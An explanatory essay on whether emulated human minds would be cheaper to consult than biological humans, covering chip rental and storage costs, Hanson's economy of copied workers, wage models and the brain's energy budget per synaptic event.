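# Whether digital people would be cheaper to query than biological humans: brain-like computing on silicon and photonic hardware

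## What is being compared, and how its cost is counted

A digital person is a human-like mind that runs as software, usually described as an emulation of a particular brain. Nobody has built one, but writers on the subject have asked whether consulting one would cost less than consulting a biological human. For example, a client might ask a structural engineer a question that takes ten minutes of thought, then ask an emulation of that engineer the same question. The engineer's answer costs a sixth of an hour's pay. The cost of the emulation's answer is the cost of running a very large computer while the emulation thinks, plus a share of the cost of creating it.

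Whether a computer organised like a brain would answer questions cheaply depends on what makes up the price of an answer, and energy may be a small part of it. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the draw of two LED bulbs, which has encouraged hope that such a computer would be cheap to run.

### Simulations and emulations

*Digital People FAQ* (Karnofsky, 2021) describes a digital person as a computer simulation of a specific person in a virtual environment, who reacts to virtual weather or a virtual inbox just as the original would. Like other software, a digital person could run at different speeds and in many copies. Karnofsky thinks a virtual office with a screen and a keyboard would be enough for most remote work, so the engineer's emulation could receive the client's problem by email and reply the same way. Karnofsky also allows for digital people who are not based on any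 human brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses the broader term "digital minds" for AI systems that show enough of certain outward traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn. The engineer's case requires the narrower meaning, because only a working copy of that engineer's brain could be expected to give that engineer's answer.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation matches the outputs of its target, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but can use any internal process to do so. An emulation matches them because it implements the target's internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

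Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the statistical patterns of the text and can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would access the memory trace or report that there was none. The model falls short because a diary holds far less information than anyone would need to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

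The distinction affects cost because a simulation can take shortcuts, while an emulation has to compute the internal machinery whether or not a given answer needs it. How much machinery to include is partly a matter of choice. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the fineness of the time steps, and they set a minimum that a model must reach to count as an emulation. A model that reaches the minimum is only a candidate, because how faithfully it predicts its original is measured separately. Each step up in detail requires more computation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a neuron model with several electrical compartments needs roughly a hundred times the computation of one that treats the neuron as a single point. Nobody yet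 knows which level of detail is enough, so the cost of an emulation can't be given as a single figure.

### Units of thought and units of computing

Neurons are brain cells that gather electrical signals and fire a brief pulse, or spike, when the signals' total reaches a threshold. The spike travels to synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences the next. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. The basic unit of work in brain-like computing is the synaptic event, which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

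Synapses also change with use, and learning and memory depend on this plasticity. Some changes fade within seconds, others build up over minutes to hours, and over days to weeks the brain grows new synapses and prunes old ones. Most demonstrations and feasibility studies leave out the slower changes and hold synapses at fixed strengths. The LessWrong essay predicts that such an emulation would behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Ten minutes of engineering judgement is close to that limit, so a cost estimate based on fixed synapses may be for an emulation that cannot finish the task.

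A computer's work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one sum or product of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a chatbot's reply takes about 100 trillion FLOP. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Similarly, power, in watts, is the rate at which a device uses energy, and energy, in joules or kilowatt-hours, is the total it uses. One watt is one joule per second and one kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so a 20-watt brain uses 12,000 joules, or 3.3 watt-hours, in ten minutes.

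### From chip rental to the price of an answer

For an emulation on rented hardware, the basic sum is short:

*Cost per person-hour = (number of chips × price per chip-hour) ÷ speed relative to life*

A person-hour is the thinking that a human does in one hour, however long a machine takes to do it. An emulation running twice as fast as a biological brain therefore yields two person-hours for each hour of machine rental. Papers on brain simulation usually report the real-time factor, which is clock time divided by simulated time, so a value below 1 means the simulation runs faster than real time.

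Counting person-hours avoids counting persons. Shiller separates the number of distinct individuals from the amount of cognitive work done, and points out that individuals become hard to tell apart once software can fork or clone itself onto other machines. A thousand copies of the engineer thinking for an hour each supply as many person-hours as one copy thinking for a thousand hours, for the same rent, though a client would be unlikely to get the same work from both.

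The LessWrong essay's estimate uses about 20,000 Nvidia H100 graphics chips at $2 an hour each, running the emulation at one to five times life speed. That gives $8,000 to $40,000 per person-hour, against about $200 for a senior knowledge worker, so the ten-minute answer costs $33 from the engineer and $1,300 to $6,700 from the emulation. All of these inputs are uncertain, even the chip price, which is the only one with a market price. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

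The number of chips is much harder to settle because it depends on three requirements. The machine must do the brain's arithmetic, hold the whole mind in memory, and carry signals between chips in time for the next step. Whichever requirement needs the most chips sets the number. Karnofsky's 2021 footnotes cover only the cost of the arithmetic. In that year, a $10,000 computer could do 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of one report's best guess for reproducing the brain's input-output behaviour. The same report's high-end figure, 10^22 FLOP/s, implied about a trillion dollars of hardware. Even this range leaves out memory and the wiring between chips, which Zanichelli and colleagues now regard as the main hardware bottlenecks for models of mammalian size.

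Speed, too, lowers the price only if the chips are already needed to hold the mind in memory and have arithmetic capacity to spare. The emulation in the LessWrong essay meets this condition, so its price per person-hour falls as it runs faster. If an operator has to double the chips to double the speed, the client gets the answer sooner for the same money.

A query is one question put to a mind, together with the thinking needed to answer it, and its price has two further terms:

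*Cost per query = (cost per person-hour × person-hours of thought) + cost of storing and loading the mind + (one-time cost of making it ÷ queries served)*

Storage matters because there are gaps between queries, and an operator who leaves the emulation on its chips pays full rent while it sits idle. Ordinary cloud storage is far cheaper. The LessWrong essay puts a brain's state, including what plasticity requires, at 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes) and cloud storage at about $20 per terabyte per month. Storage would therefore cost $60,000 to $100,000 a month, roughly the cost of two hours of running at $40,000 an hour. But the operator then has to reload the emulation and pay rent on the chips while the data arrive. Each minute of loading adds about $670, twenty times the engineer's whole fee for the answer. A language model largely avoids this problem because one loaded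 copy can serve many users at once.

The last term covers the scan of the brain and the research needed to turn it into a running model. The essay estimates that the scan would cost about $4 billion with an optimised form of expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve its synapses, and on the order of $100 billion with today's electron microscopes. Research into how neurons change over time might add $100 million to $10 billion, depending on how many measurements it takes, though all emulations could share much of that cost. Spread over a million queries, $4 billion adds $4,000 to each, and over a billion queries it adds $4. The one-time cost per query can therefore be small for an emulation that runs constantly and in many copies, but it stays high for one that answers a question a week. The essay calls these estimates rough, and the appendices behind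 many of them were produced with an AI model, so they are a better guide to which terms are large than to their exact values.

Estimates of chatbot energy use rely on the same kind of division. Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Similarly, a professional's fee has to cover years of training and the hours without clients.

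### Joules and dollars

A 20-watt brain uses 0.02 kilowatt-hours of energy in an hour. American households paid an average of 18.16 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, and industrial customers paid 9.64 cents, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). At the household price, 0.02 kilowatt-hours of electricity costs about a third of a cent.

Brains run on food, which costs more than electricity for the same energy. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day for $10 is buying 2.3 kilowatt-hours at more than $4 each, so running the brain for an hour costs about 9 cents. The brain's energy is a negligible part of a $200 fee whether it is priced as food or as electricity. The client is paying for a scarce skill and for whatever else the engineer could have done with the hour. If engineers' brains drew 200 watts, their fees would barely change.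 The brain's efficiency therefore does very little to make a human cheap to consult.

Energy is also a minor part of the cost of rented chips, though less extremely so. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* models a typical American facility with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment and estimates a total cost of $8.5 million a year per megawatt. It assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity, and that cooling and other overheads add 14% to its consumption. Each megawatt of equipment then uses about 7.1 million kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $0.59 million, or about 7% of the total. Most of the rest is the purchase price of servers, networks and buildings, spread over their working lives.

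Electricity's share of the cost depends on how long the equipment is assumed to last. If it lasts three years, the facility costs about $13 billion a year, and electricity is less than 5% of that. If it lasts seven, the annual cost is about $7 billion, and electricity is 8%. Ostrovsky, who writes for the same research group and so is not an independent source, concludes that energy generally costs little compared with hardware, and that operators who can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

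If a chip did the same work at the same price for a thousandth of the energy, the lower electricity bill would cut the annual cost of Epoch AI's facility by at most 7%. The total saving might be somewhat larger, because the facility would also need less cooling equipment and fewer substations. A chip that used as much power as before but sold for half the price would save more.

Energy efficiency determines which option is cheaper only where energy is a large part of the price. This can clearly be the case in battery-powered devices. It would also be the case in data centres if hardware became cheap enough. If everything except electricity cost a tenth of what it does now, electricity would make up about 43% of the total. Brain-like hardware might also save money by needing fewer or simpler chips, in which case its low energy use would be a side benefit. According to Ostrovsky, less than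 half the power in an AI data centre reaches the chips, so energy measurements at the chip can leave out most of the power the operator pays for.

### Cheaper than a human, or cheaper than another machine

A digital person is cheaper than a human if a query costs less than the human's fee for the same answer. Whether a brain-like design is the cheapest way to get that answer from a machine is a separate question, which depends on the cost of using other machines rather than on human pay. Emulated engineers, for example, might undercut human engineers and still lose their clients to software that doesn't resemble a brain. Chips that compute with spikes might also be the cheapest hardware for certain tasks without ever running a person.

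Shiller leaves open whether person-like AIs or specialised tools with little personality will do most of the cognitive work that machines take over, and sees no obvious reason for AI cognition to resemble ours. The LessWrong essay predicts that purpose-built AI will beat emulations on almost any task. It argues that much of the brain's computation serves functions that abstract thought does not need, and that a faithful copy has to reproduce all of it.

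The emulation's competitors depend on what the client means by "the same answer". If the client wants to know whether a beam will hold, any machine that gets it right is a competitor. But if the client wants this engineer's judgement, with the memories and habits that go into it, a model like the diary-trained one is a poor substitute on anything the written record doesn't cover, and the emulation's only real competitor is the engineer.

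## Hanson's economy of emulated workers

To avoid a loss, an emulation's owner would have to charge at least the running cost of each answer, but an owner with no competitors could charge far more. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that competition would push the price down almost to the running cost, and that human wages for the same work would fall with it. His argument doesn't show how low the running cost would be. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that emulations are cheap to make and works out the consequences.

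### One lawyer, many copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares emulating a brain to porting software to a new machine, which programmers can do without understanding how the software works. The builders would need good models of small parts such as neurons and synapses, and a record of how one particular brain connects them. The first emulation of a person might cost a great deal, but the second would need only another computer.

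Hanson imagines someone offering to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. The lawyer would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, while the copy would start with only her skills. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends largely on what it could earn. If fees are high, the copy could even borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. She keeps making copies as long as a lawyer's fees cover the hardware, the loan and the lowest standard of living she would accept. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers fees, so she stops when fees just cover these costs.

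Most emulated lawyers might refuse such offers, but a few willing ones could fill the whole market, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep fees up. The fee then falls to roughly the lowest that any competent emulated lawyer will accept. There are more contract lawyers than before, but a large share of them are copies of one person, and many of the earlier lawyers have lost their work.

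Hanson expects selection to bring that minimum close to the cost of hardware. Lenders would look for capable people who are content to work for little, because their copies are the likeliest to repay, so undemanding minds would multiply fastest. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson describes the resulting wage as a sum of three parts:

*Wage = cost of renting and running the hardware + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to make two productive emulations compete for the job*

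With a million copies, the training term is close to zero. *The Age of Em* estimates that once the market has emulations of about 1,000 people and about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, the total for almost all jobs will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. If hardware and utilities cost $50 an hour, a client could pay up to $200, which is what the human engineer already charges.

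The argument is weaker when the client wants one particular engineer, because copies of other engineers are then poor substitutes. Hanson notes that a family of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make to control its price, much as a software company charges well above the cost of one more download. A 2016 critique on the economics site Econlib argues that if employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, they will presumably choose humble workaholics with little personal life. The critique uses this to object to Hanson's predicting emulations' behaviour from that of ordinary people, but it supports his case on prices, since such workers would ask for less. However, the cheap answers would then come from people who suit mass copying, and they may not include the engineer the client wants.

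### Human pay and the price of computers

Copies of a lawyer lower the pay of human lawyers for the same reason that they lower one another's. A client who can get an equally good contract for less has no reason to pay more. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), builds this into a standard model of economic growth, in which total output is

*Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ*

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour is the sum of human and machine workers, so each machine worker can replace one human worker.

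Investors will pay for a machine worker only if its wages cover the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper. Suppose the hardware for one worker costs $100,000, the interest rate is 5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of about 35% a year. The machine must then earn about 40% of its price, or $40,000 a year. If it could earn more, investors would build more of them until it couldn't. Humans who do the same work also earn $40,000. Two years later the hardware costs $50,000 and everyone earns $20,000, although the humans are as skilled as they were before. (The model leaves out electricity and wear, which would slow the fall.)

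In Hanson's model, nobody builds machine workers while computers are expensive, and human wages rise with output per person because ordinary computers make people more productive. The model is therefore consistent with two centuries of machines raising pay, even though it predicts that wages will eventually fall. With Hanson's numbers, which are best read as illustrative, the economy grows by 4.3% a year before machine workers arrive and by 45% a year afterwards. Pay per worker falls while total income rises rapidly, so people who own a steady share of the capital get richer, but people who live on wages do not. Hanson defends the growth rates partly by citing his earlier projection that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, which did not happen.

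Human wages can avoid the fall in two of Hanson's variations. In one, people insist on getting some services from humans, perhaps for status, and pay for those services can grow with the economy. In the other, which has many kinds of job, humans keep the jobs where their advantage over computers is greatest. Their pay still eventually falls nearly as fast as computer prices unless that advantage grows without limit from one job to the next.

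### Paying only for the minutes of thought

An emulation that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen occupies its hardware all day, so each working hour costs three hours' rent. In the io9 interview, Hanson describes a cheaper arrangement in which the operator copies a rested emulation, lets the copy work for eight hours and then ends it, so each working hour costs one hour's rent. Hanson calls these short-lived copies spurs. *The Age of Em* estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three. A factor of two fits the twelve-hour working day that Hanson expects of most emulations.

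The rent for an emulation's off-hours can decide whether it or a human gets the job. Suppose the hardware for an emulated engineer rents for $90 an hour at human speed. An emulation that runs around the clock but works eight hours a day has to charge $270 per working hour, or $45 for a ten-minute answer, while a human engineer charges $33. A spur, which runs only for those ten minutes, gives the same answer for $15.

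Spurs can also share preparation. An emulated engineer might spend three hours reading a building's plans, at a cost of $270. If the operator saves the engineer's state at that point, a hundred spurs can each start from there and answer a different question, so the reading adds $2.70 to each answer. Between questions, the operator pays only for storage.

Storage costs are not negligible at present prices, however. The LessWrong essay puts the cost of storing one brain's state at $60,000 to $100,000 a month. That is $600 to $1,000 per answer for a mind that receives a hundred questions a month, and 6 to 10 cents for one that receives a million. Hanson assumes far cheaper storage, since emulations in *The Age of Em* can afford to archive themselves every five minutes of their experience. The book also assumes that copying a mind into blank hardware is easy. If loading took ten minutes, a ten-minute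 spur at life speed would cost twice as much.

A spur's other drawback is that what it learns is lost when it ends. If the client's second question builds on the first answer, the operator has to save that spur's state or pay to brief another one. Hanson still expects spurs to do most of the work, and many of their tasks to take about an hour.

All this assumes that the law lets operators end copies and that the copies accept it. Hanson compares the loss to forgetting a party after drinking too much, and argues that minds who take it more seriously will lose business to minds who don't. Legislators might also take the loss more seriously. *Digital People FAQ* imagines rules under which every digital person starts with a prepaid contract to keep running until at least 100 years after the original's birth. A copy of a 50-year-old engineer would then have to run for at least 50 years, or about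 438,000 hours. At $90 an hour, the ten-minute answer would cost about $39 million.

Hanson and Karnofsky both suggest retiring a copy to a slower speed instead of ending it. The 50 years would cost about $39,000 at a thousandth of life speed and $39 at a millionth. But at a millionth, the copy would experience only 26 minutes in those 50 years, and a court might not accept that this fulfilled the contract.

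### Why a slow mind still costs money

Slow retirement depends on Hanson's claim that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, at least from a millionth of life speed to a million times life speed. A person-hour would then cost about the same at any speed in that range. At a thousand times life speed, the ten-minute answer would arrive in 0.6 seconds for about the same money.

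Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, written for the research project AI Impacts, explains why this breaks down for slow minds. Halving the speed halves the arithmetic, but the computer still has to hold the whole mind in memory. In symbols,

*Cost per person-hour = arithmetic cost + (memory cost per clock hour ÷ speed relative to life)*

Memory is a small part of the cost at high speeds. Below the speed at which the computing and memory terms are equal, memory makes up most of the cost, and slowing down further saves almost nothing per clock hour. Using the prices of computing and memory at the time, Hanson estimated that the slowest worthwhile speed was between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. Grace points out that a mind running at that middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced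 about a year.

On graphics chips, the crossover comes at a far higher speed. Memory determines how many chips the LessWrong essay's emulation needs, so halving its speed would not reduce the rent. An operator could run many slow minds in turn on the same chips and keep the waiting minds in cheaper storage, but each mind would have to be loaded for its turn, and the storage would cost money continuously. At today's cloud prices, storing one retired copy for 50 years would cost at least $36 million, about as much as running it at life speed for the same period at $90 an hour. Slow retirement would be cheap only if storage became much cheaper, or if copies of the same person could share most of their stored data.

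### Three prices for an hour of emulated thought

The effect on the human engineer depends on how the emulation's running cost compares with the human wage. The table shows three possible running costs for an emulation exactly as good as an engineer who charges $200 an hour.

| Running cost per person-hour | Cheapest ten-minute answer | Who gets the work | Human pay | Chips, energy and land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
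| $800 | $33, from the human | Humans, apart from rush jobs and rare experts | $200, and free to rise | Hardly affected |
| $200 | $33, from either | Both | Cannot rise much above $200 | Chip rents begin to follow the demand for engineers |
| $50 | $8, from the emulation | Mostly emulations | Falls towards $50 | Demand rises for all three, and whatever is scarce gets dearer |

At $800 an hour, an emulation can still find clients who need a hundred hours of one person's thought by tomorrow morning, or who want an expert who charges more than that. Current estimates of the hourly price are well above $800.

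At $200, the labour market and the chip market become linked. If a building boom raises demand for engineers, firms rent more chips instead of offering higher pay. A chip shortage raises chip rents, which makes emulations more expensive than people, and firms give some of the work back to humans.

At $50, the outcome depends on how quickly factories can make chips. Suppose chip rent accounts for $45 of the $50. While the number of chips is fixed, operators bid against one another until the rent approaches $195 and the hour costs $200 again. The client still pays $33, the engineer keeps the old wage, and the chip owners collect the difference. The shortage could be severe. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts the computing capacity of the whole economy at 10^21 FLOP/s and that of one brain at 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s. On those figures, all the world's computers together could run 1,000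 to 100,000 minds. The capacity figure rests on a 2023 estimate and is now too low, but even a hundredfold increase would allow at most 10 million emulated workers.

As the number of chips grows, the fee falls, and engineers have to accept $50 an hour or do something else. Someone who needs $15 an hour to live on can get by on $50, but not if the fee falls further to $5. Hanson wrote in *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) that once an emulation rents for well below human subsistence wages, emulations quickly dominate the economy and most humans have to retire, living comfortably on their investments. People without investments would need charity or public support.

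Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do every human job, but its reasoning applies equally to emulations. If machine workers multiply faster than factories and roads, each additional worker produces less. New inventions and new factories could offset this for many years, and wages might even rise. Eventually the limits would be land and energy, which investment can't expand indefinitely, and farmers would have to outbid data centres for both. In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below the cost of food because workers would starve. With machine workers, wages could fall to the cost of the machines' energy. The essay accepts that people could still find work, since, as economists sometimes reply, they will always have a comparative advantage in something, but this doesn't ensure that the work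 pays enough to buy food. Expensive land and energy would also raise the cost of running an emulation, so the price of its answers would stop falling.

A government could keep fees up with a minimum wage for emulations or a ban on copying. Hanson expects business to move to places without such laws, or to secretly made copies, and thinks enforcement might have to be draconian. In his 1994 essay, he recommends taxing copies and giving the proceeds to the people who lose out because of them.

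### Expensive at first, then cheap

Karnofsky (2021), in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, draws heavily on *The Age of Em* but finds the book overly specific and doubts that a real world of digital people would look much like the one it describes. The companion FAQ tells a story in which brain scanning is modestly priced from the beginning. In a footnote, Karnofsky says this was for simplicity and expects digital people to be very expensive at first, then become cheaper very quickly.

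Karnofsky attributes the expected fall in price to a feedback loop, which he describes in a footnote on Cold Takes, the blog where the essay appeared. Making computers takes raw materials, research, manufacturing and energy. Digital people could design better chips and solar panels, and direct robots that mine and build. This would make computers cheaper, so more digital people could run and lower the price further. They could also make hundreds of temporary copies of themselves to try different approaches to a problem, then keep and multiply the copy that did best.

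The feedback can start only if the first digital people are worth their cost. At $800 an hour, an emulated chip designer costs as much as four human designers, so it has to achieve more than the four would. Karnofsky expects advanced AI to come first and to speed up science enough to make digital people possible, perhaps within decades. In that case AI would do the early research, but it could also go on designing chips without emulations.

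Hanson's growth paper also shows how sensitive such feedbacks are. In one variation, technology improves with experience of production. When the share of output that depends on human labour alone drops from 25% to 24.1%, the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months, and at 24%, growth accelerates without limit. Without the feedback, the drop to 24.1% shortens the doubling time only to 14 years. Because a change of one percentage point affects the results so much, the model can show that a rapid fall in prices is possible but is little help in predicting when one will come.

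Hanson's scenario depends on emulations arriving before other human-level AI. *The Age of Em* puts AI research at less than halfway to human abilities at that point. Hanson based this forecast partly on asking experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had advanced in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human level, which implied another two to four centuries. Progress since then has made the forecast untenable, and language models are already an alternative for the kind of question a client would ask an emulated engineer.

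### When any program can replace the worker

The wage argument itself doesn't need emulations, only a machine that can do the worker's job. Restrepo models an economy in which people and computing resources, or compute, can both do every kind of work:

*Work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ α)*

Here α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. A worker's pay can't exceed α times the value of a unit of compute for long, because employers would switch to machines. If replacing an hour of engineering takes ten chip-hours worth $3 each, the engineer's pay can't stay above $30 an hour. People do best by moving to whichever of their tasks takes the most compute to reproduce. Humans may continue to do all of some kinds of work, but only because that work pays too little to justify using the chips.

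A working emulation would put an upper limit on α for every desk job, since it could do whatever the person it copies could do. But α depends on the cheapest method available. If an emulation needs 20,000 chip-hours to do an hour of engineering and another program needs ten, the other program determines the engineer's pay and the emulation gets no work.

Restrepo is more optimistic than Hanson about wages as a whole. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, but total wages never fall below their level before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. Restrepo assumes that extra compute adds the same amount to output however much there already is, so its value settles at a constant level and supports wages, whereas in Hanson's model returns diminish and computers keep getting cheaper, which lowers wages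 too. Restrepo concedes that total wages could fall below their earlier level if production also needs other finite resources, since the zone without AGI would have to compete for them. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give rare earth minerals as an example.

How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If the programs exist but chips are scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If chips are plentiful but a program is missing, wages drop suddenly when someone completes the program for a worker's last unautomated task. Emulations that start out very expensive would fall under the first case, and human engineers would have time to anticipate them.

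They might have a long time. Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, and cite figures showing that annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Graphics chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If the cost of an emulated hour started at the LessWrong essay's $8,000 to $40,000 and halved every two years, as computer prices do in Hanson's example, it would reach the engineer's $200 in 11 to 15 years. If it fell by 8% a year, it would take 44 to 64 years.

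## The human brain: what 20 watts pays for

The brain is the only machine that already runs a human mind, and it uses about 20 watts. It takes in this power as glucose, and less than half reaches the working parts of the neurons. Cells first turn the glucose into ATP, the molecule that powers most of what they do, and lose much of the energy as heat. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues, 2026) follows an audit in which 17 watts of glucose yield 6.2 watts of ATP, of which 3.1 watts go to the grey matter of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) uses a higher yield and calculates 9.6 watts of usable power for the whole brain.

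### Standing costs and signals

A resting neuron keeps its interior about 70 millivolts below its surroundings. Sodium ions constantly leak in, and pumps in the cell membrane push them back out, using one ATP molecule for every three ions. A spike lets in more sodium as it runs along the axon, the neuron's output fibre. When the spike reaches a synapse, the sending neuron releases a packet of chemical transmitter, usually glutamate, which opens channels in the receiving neuron and lets in still more sodium. The brain uses most of its signalling energy to pump sodium back out.

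Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated how much energy each of these processes uses in rodents. They attributed 47% of the signalling energy to spikes, 34% to glutamate's effects on the receiving neuron and 13% to the resting potential. The figure for spikes relied on old measurements from the squid giant axon, where sodium and potassium currents overlap so much that four times the necessary sodium has to enter. In 2009, experimenters found an excess of only 24% in mammalian cortical neurons. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) therefore recalculated the budget in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, and the share for spikes fell to 21% while the share for the receiving neuron rose to 50%. A more recent review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, accepts the correction and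 adds that the early budgets may have underestimated the energy used to recycle transmitter packets.

These percentages leave out housekeeping, such as replacing proteins and moving materials around the cell. Three energy budgets that include it differ a good deal. One is Howarth and colleagues' own. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) gives another by scaling the rodent figures up to human neurons, and *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives the third in a review of more recent work.

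| Share of all energy used | Howarth and colleagues, rat cortex | Lennie, human cortex | Jamadar and colleagues, grey matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting potentials | 15% | 38% | 20% |
| Spikes | 16% | 13%, including currents at synapses | 9% |
| Synapses | 44% | Under 2% for releasing and recycling transmitter | 61% |
| Housekeeping | 25% | About half | 11% |

Lennie's column looks so different mainly because its firing rate is much lower. Human neurons are larger than rat neurons and have more synapses, so each spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in the rat. Yet a gram of human cortex burns glucose at only a third of the rat's rate. Once the cortex has met the energy needs that don't depend on firing, it has enough left for an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, whereas Howarth and colleagues assume 4. Lennie's figure for the energy per spike still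 includes the inefficiency of squid axons, but removing it raises the rate only to about 0.23.

Much of the brain's energy use is therefore fixed. The fixed share is even higher in the white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, where Jamadar and colleagues attribute 82% of the energy to resting potentials and housekeeping. They also report that goal-directed thinking uses only about 5% more energy than rest. The engineer's brain uses 12,000 joules during ten minutes on a client's question, only about 600 more than it would have used at rest.

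Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, divide the energy by purpose instead of by process. They estimate that computation in the cortex uses 0.1 watts of ATP, while communication, which includes spikes and the release of transmitter, uses 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as computation. By Howarth and colleagues' percentages, currents in the receiving neurons would use about 1.2 of the 3.1 watts in cortical grey matter. Counting all of that as computation would give a ratio nearer 3 than 35, though communication would still use more energy.

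### What one synaptic event costs

One way to estimate the energy of a synaptic event is to count the ions involved. BioNumbers' *The sum of energy expended per vesicle of glutamate released* lists Attwell and Laughlin's total of 164,000 ATP molecules for one packet of transmitter. About 23,000 of them go to releasing and recycling the transmitter, and nearly all the others to pumping out the ions that it lets into the receiving neuron. Tonielli and colleagues put the energy of one ATP molecule in brain tissue at 9.8 × 10^-20 joules, so the packet takes 16 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). Other estimates are similar. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, quotes the physicist Karlheinz Meier's rounder estimate of 10 femtojoules, and Markovic, Mizrahi and colleagues (2020), in *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing*, give 26.

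Not every spike that arrives at a synapse releases a packet, though. Lennie assumes half of them don't, in which case an arriving spike uses about 8 femtojoules on average.

The other way to estimate the energy per synaptic event is to divide the brain's total power by the number of events per second. If each of its 170 trillion synapses receives one spike a second, 20 watts comes to 118 femtojoules per event, seven times the estimate from counting ions.

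Most of the gap is overhead, because the division assigns each event a share of the energy used for resting potentials, housekeeping and spikes on their way to the synapse, as well as the heat lost in making ATP. Removing this overhead brings the two figures closer together. In the audit that Tonielli and colleagues use, about 36% of the energy in glucose ends up in ATP, which reduces the 118 femtojoules to 43. If synapses use 44% of that, as Howarth and colleagues estimate for rat cortex, 19 femtojoules remain.

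The match is this close partly by luck, because nobody knows the average firing rate well. At Lennie's 0.16 spikes a second, the same division gives about 740 femtojoules per event, and at 4 a second it gives 29. The number of synapses is also uncertain. Lennie's densities imply about 330 trillion in the cortex alone, almost twice the figure used here for the whole brain. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (Karbowski, 2012) avoids part of the problem by comparing measured glucose use with measured synapse density in the same tissue. In primate cortex, each synapse accounts for 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules, or 16 to 27 femtojoules, a second. At one spike a second, this is also the energy per event, including the cortex's overheads.

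Which energy estimate to use depends on the comparison. The one from the ion count suits a comparison with the energy of a single multiplier circuit, and the whole-brain figure suits a comparison with the power a complete chip draws.

### Operations per joule

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, makes the second comparison. The inputs are 20 watts, a mean firing rate of 0.7 spikes a second and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses:

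*Synaptic operations per joule = (number of synapses × spikes per second) ÷ watts*

The result is 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule, or 286 to 29 femtojoules per operation. The tenfold range comes entirely from uncertainty about the number of synapses.

Olin-Ammentorp then compares this with a survey of 170 AI chips, counting one multiplication as one synaptic operation. Most of the chips don't reach even 3.5 trillion operations per joule. Some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers match or exceed it, and if the trend continues, a digital multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic operation within the next decade.

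Counting each synaptic event as one multiplication favors the chip, as Olin-Ammentorp concedes. An emulation may need many more steps to reproduce what a cell does with its inputs. Of two standard neuron models that Sandberg cites, one takes 13 floating-point operations to simulate a millisecond and the other takes 1,200. A chip that matched the brain in multiplications would still be far behind it in neurons simulated with the second model.

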